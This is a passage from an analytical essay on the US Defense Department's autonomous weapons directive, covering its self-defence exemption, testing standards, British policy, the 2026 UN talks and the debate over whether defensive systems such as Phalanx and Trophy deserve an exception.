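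For the ship's missile, the answer depends on whether an officer or the ship chooses the target, and on when the missile is fired. If an officer picks out the aircraft and orders the shot, the engagement is semi-autonomous, and the captain of the Vincennes would have satisfied this part of the directive. If the ship fires by itself, two terms in the exception become hard to apply. The department's dictionary defines "materiel" broadly enough to include a military aircraft, so a fighter seems to qualify even though the missile will probably kill its pilot. A reader who thinks the word was meant to keep people from being targets would disagree. And an aircraft 60 kilometres away that has not fired may not be making an "attempted" attack. Automatic fire at an anti-ship missile fits the exception well, but automatic fire at the aircraft carrying it fits only if the aircraft's approach counts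 as the attack.

All of this depends on how the department intends to use the weapon. A system built to stop missiles keeps its exemption even if it later mistakes an airliner for a missile. Under the directive, that would be an "unintended engagement", which testing and training are supposed to make rare.

### What testing has to show

The 2012 directive required testing, training and doctrine to "ensure" that weapons worked as anticipated. In the 2023 text, the main policy paragraph requires these measures only to "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons will do so, but the section on testing still describes its purpose as "to ensure" this.

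"Sufficient confidence" is the more accurate wording, because no test programme can guarantee what a weapon will do in war. Even if all 62 of the later live-fire tests of Trophy had succeeded, they would have shown with 95% confidence only that its failure rate under those conditions was below about 5%. Showing that the rate was below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 tests without a failure. But the new wording makes the duty harder to enforce, because the directive gives no number for "sufficient". The directive makes the research under secretary responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, and a service could reasonably set a much stricter threshold for an interceptor than for a jammer.

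The directive defines failure to include human error, decoys and poor interaction between people and machines. It also states that minimising failure does not mean never engaging, so a missed threat matters as well as a mistaken shot. Tests have to include adversaries who adapt, which is difficult on a range. In a June 2026 letter on the rewrite, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon how it would prevent enemies from manipulating autonomous weapons to cause friendly fire or civilian harm, and what protected civilians in host countries (Gallego, 2026).

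Exempt systems must also be tested, but they skip a useful set of checks by senior officials. Before a non-exempt system is developed, the three senior officials must verify, among other things, that its design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets". For a vehicle interceptor, the non-targets are the infantry beside it. If the interceptor is exempt, engineers must still follow the military's general safety standard and lawyers must still review the weapon, but no official at that level has to confirm that the infantry were considered.

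The exemption also covers software changes. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms change substantially. An exempt system didn't need that approval in the first place, so engineers can replace its classification software and return it to service after testing the change. This difference matters more as software performs more of a system's functions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. Under that definition, a new classifier for a ship's radar might need a review even if the missiles stayed the same.

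After fielding a system, the services must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more tests. If the directive covered missile warners, moving a helicopter to a new war would be such a change when its warner's threat list was written for a different one. Some evidence suggests that monitoring is a weak point. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of officials on ten military AI projects by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The result is weak evidence about missile defences in particular, because the ten came from more than 300 projects and included tools that are not weapons, and the guidelines come from a separate 2021 memo.

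The department has also sped up approval of defences against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises an order that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026. Under the order, legal reviews of these weapons should take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the information. Approvers will issue interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Avoiding duplicate reviews is sensible, since a base left undefended during a review is also at risk. However, false alarms depend heavily on the surroundings, so moving a system from a desert range to a base near an airport ought to count as a material change even if the equipment is identical.

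### British policy

Australia's coalition partners use three different policy formulas, according to The Cove, a professional website of the Australian Army. The American one is "appropriate levels of human judgment". The British Ministry of Defence's June 2022 policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can provide this by supervising the system in real time or by setting its operating limits beforehand. The ministry also stated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any.

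Britain needs no special exception for local defence, because a Royal Navy crew that sets speed limits on its Phalanx and then lets it fire at missiles counts as human involvement under British policy. The American directive would classify the same gun as autonomous but exempt it from senior review. The practical result is much the same, but the directive at least requires someone to record that the weapon is autonomous and why it qualifies for the exemption. The British formula is simpler and works better for an interceptor that nobody can stop in flight. However, almost any weapon has operating limits set by somebody, so the formula excludes very little until the ministry explains how tight those limits must be.

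### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. Before their review conference in Geneva in November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements for a possible set of rules but had not settled whether the rules would be binding.

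There is still no treaty specific to autonomous weapons, though the general laws of war apply to them. In October, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations. The conference ended early on 21 November with a two-year mandate. Under it, experts will develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that "develop" was chosen because some delegations objected to "negotiate". According to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among the opponents.

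The agreed mandate, as officials and journalists have described it, does not treat defensive systems separately. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) defines the weapons under discussion as those that can select and engage targets without human intervention in those functions. Phalanx and Trophy would both meet that definition in their automatic modes. They would probably be regulated rather than banned, because the International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit only unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

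An earlier draft would have caused more difficulty. RTVI, citing The Washington Post, reports that American and Russian diplomats removed several safeguards on 4 September, the last day of a session. One would have required a person to check AI-selected targets before a strike, and others would have required systems to be predictable and reliable. If the first had applied to self-protection, it would have ruled out any AI-based interceptor against a grenade fired from 100 metres away. That is a good reason to exempt such interceptors from the check, but not to drop it for attacks that people plan hours ahead. It also does not explain why the diplomats removed the reliability requirement, since tank crews want reliable systems too.

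### Should defence have an exception?

The American exception rests on the claims that some attacks arrive too fast for a person to approve each response and that the targets are objects. Hawley criticises Patriot's automatic mode but accepts the first claim for large missile attacks. The contributor to War on the Rocks argues more broadly that forces without reliable communications will need autonomous weapons and that people remain accountable for authorising force beforehand.

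Watts and Bode, in their work for Drone Wars UK, argue that decades of automated air defence have reduced operators to a nominal role and made that role seem an acceptable standard of human control. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the directive as a whole an inadequate response to the risks. The coalition Stop Killer Robots wants a ban on weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control. In its *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch joined Stop Killer Robots and Amnesty International in warning that wide deployment could weaken long-standing legal limits that protect civilians.

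The argument from time is very strong for a grenade but much weaker for a subsonic missile, which may leave an officer a minute to decide. The directive covers both because it does not define how little time makes an attack time-critical. The argument from materiel targets has a more serious flaw, because limiting a weapon to objects protects people only to the extent that the system identifies its targets correctly. The Patriot crew that killed two British airmen in 2003 believed it was firing at an anti-radar missile, which is clearly a materiel target.

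The critics are right that a person's presence often adds little. The students who followed most of a computer's wrong instructions were supervisors on paper, and so were the people who fired on the Tornado. It is harder to show that air defence lowered standards elsewhere. According to NDTV, American targeting doctrine from April 2026 describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which is much like a ship's gun in automatic mode. But the stated reason is the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI, so the resemblance only suggests a link to air defence.

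A ban on all weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control could also do harm, depending on what counts as meaningful control. If humans must have a chance to stop each shot, armies would have to remove active protection systems from their vehicles, and crews would die from rockets that those systems could have stopped. If humans only need to choose when to switch the system on, the ban would change little for these vehicles.

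The department could answer much of the criticism without giving up the exception. It could stop calling responses supervised when nobody has time to intervene, and require evidence that the sensors can distinguish the intended targets from friendly aircraft and people nearby. It could also limit automatic fire to attacks that leave a trained operator too little time to respond. Firing at a single subsonic missile detected at the horizon would then require an officer's approval, but firing at six arriving together would not.
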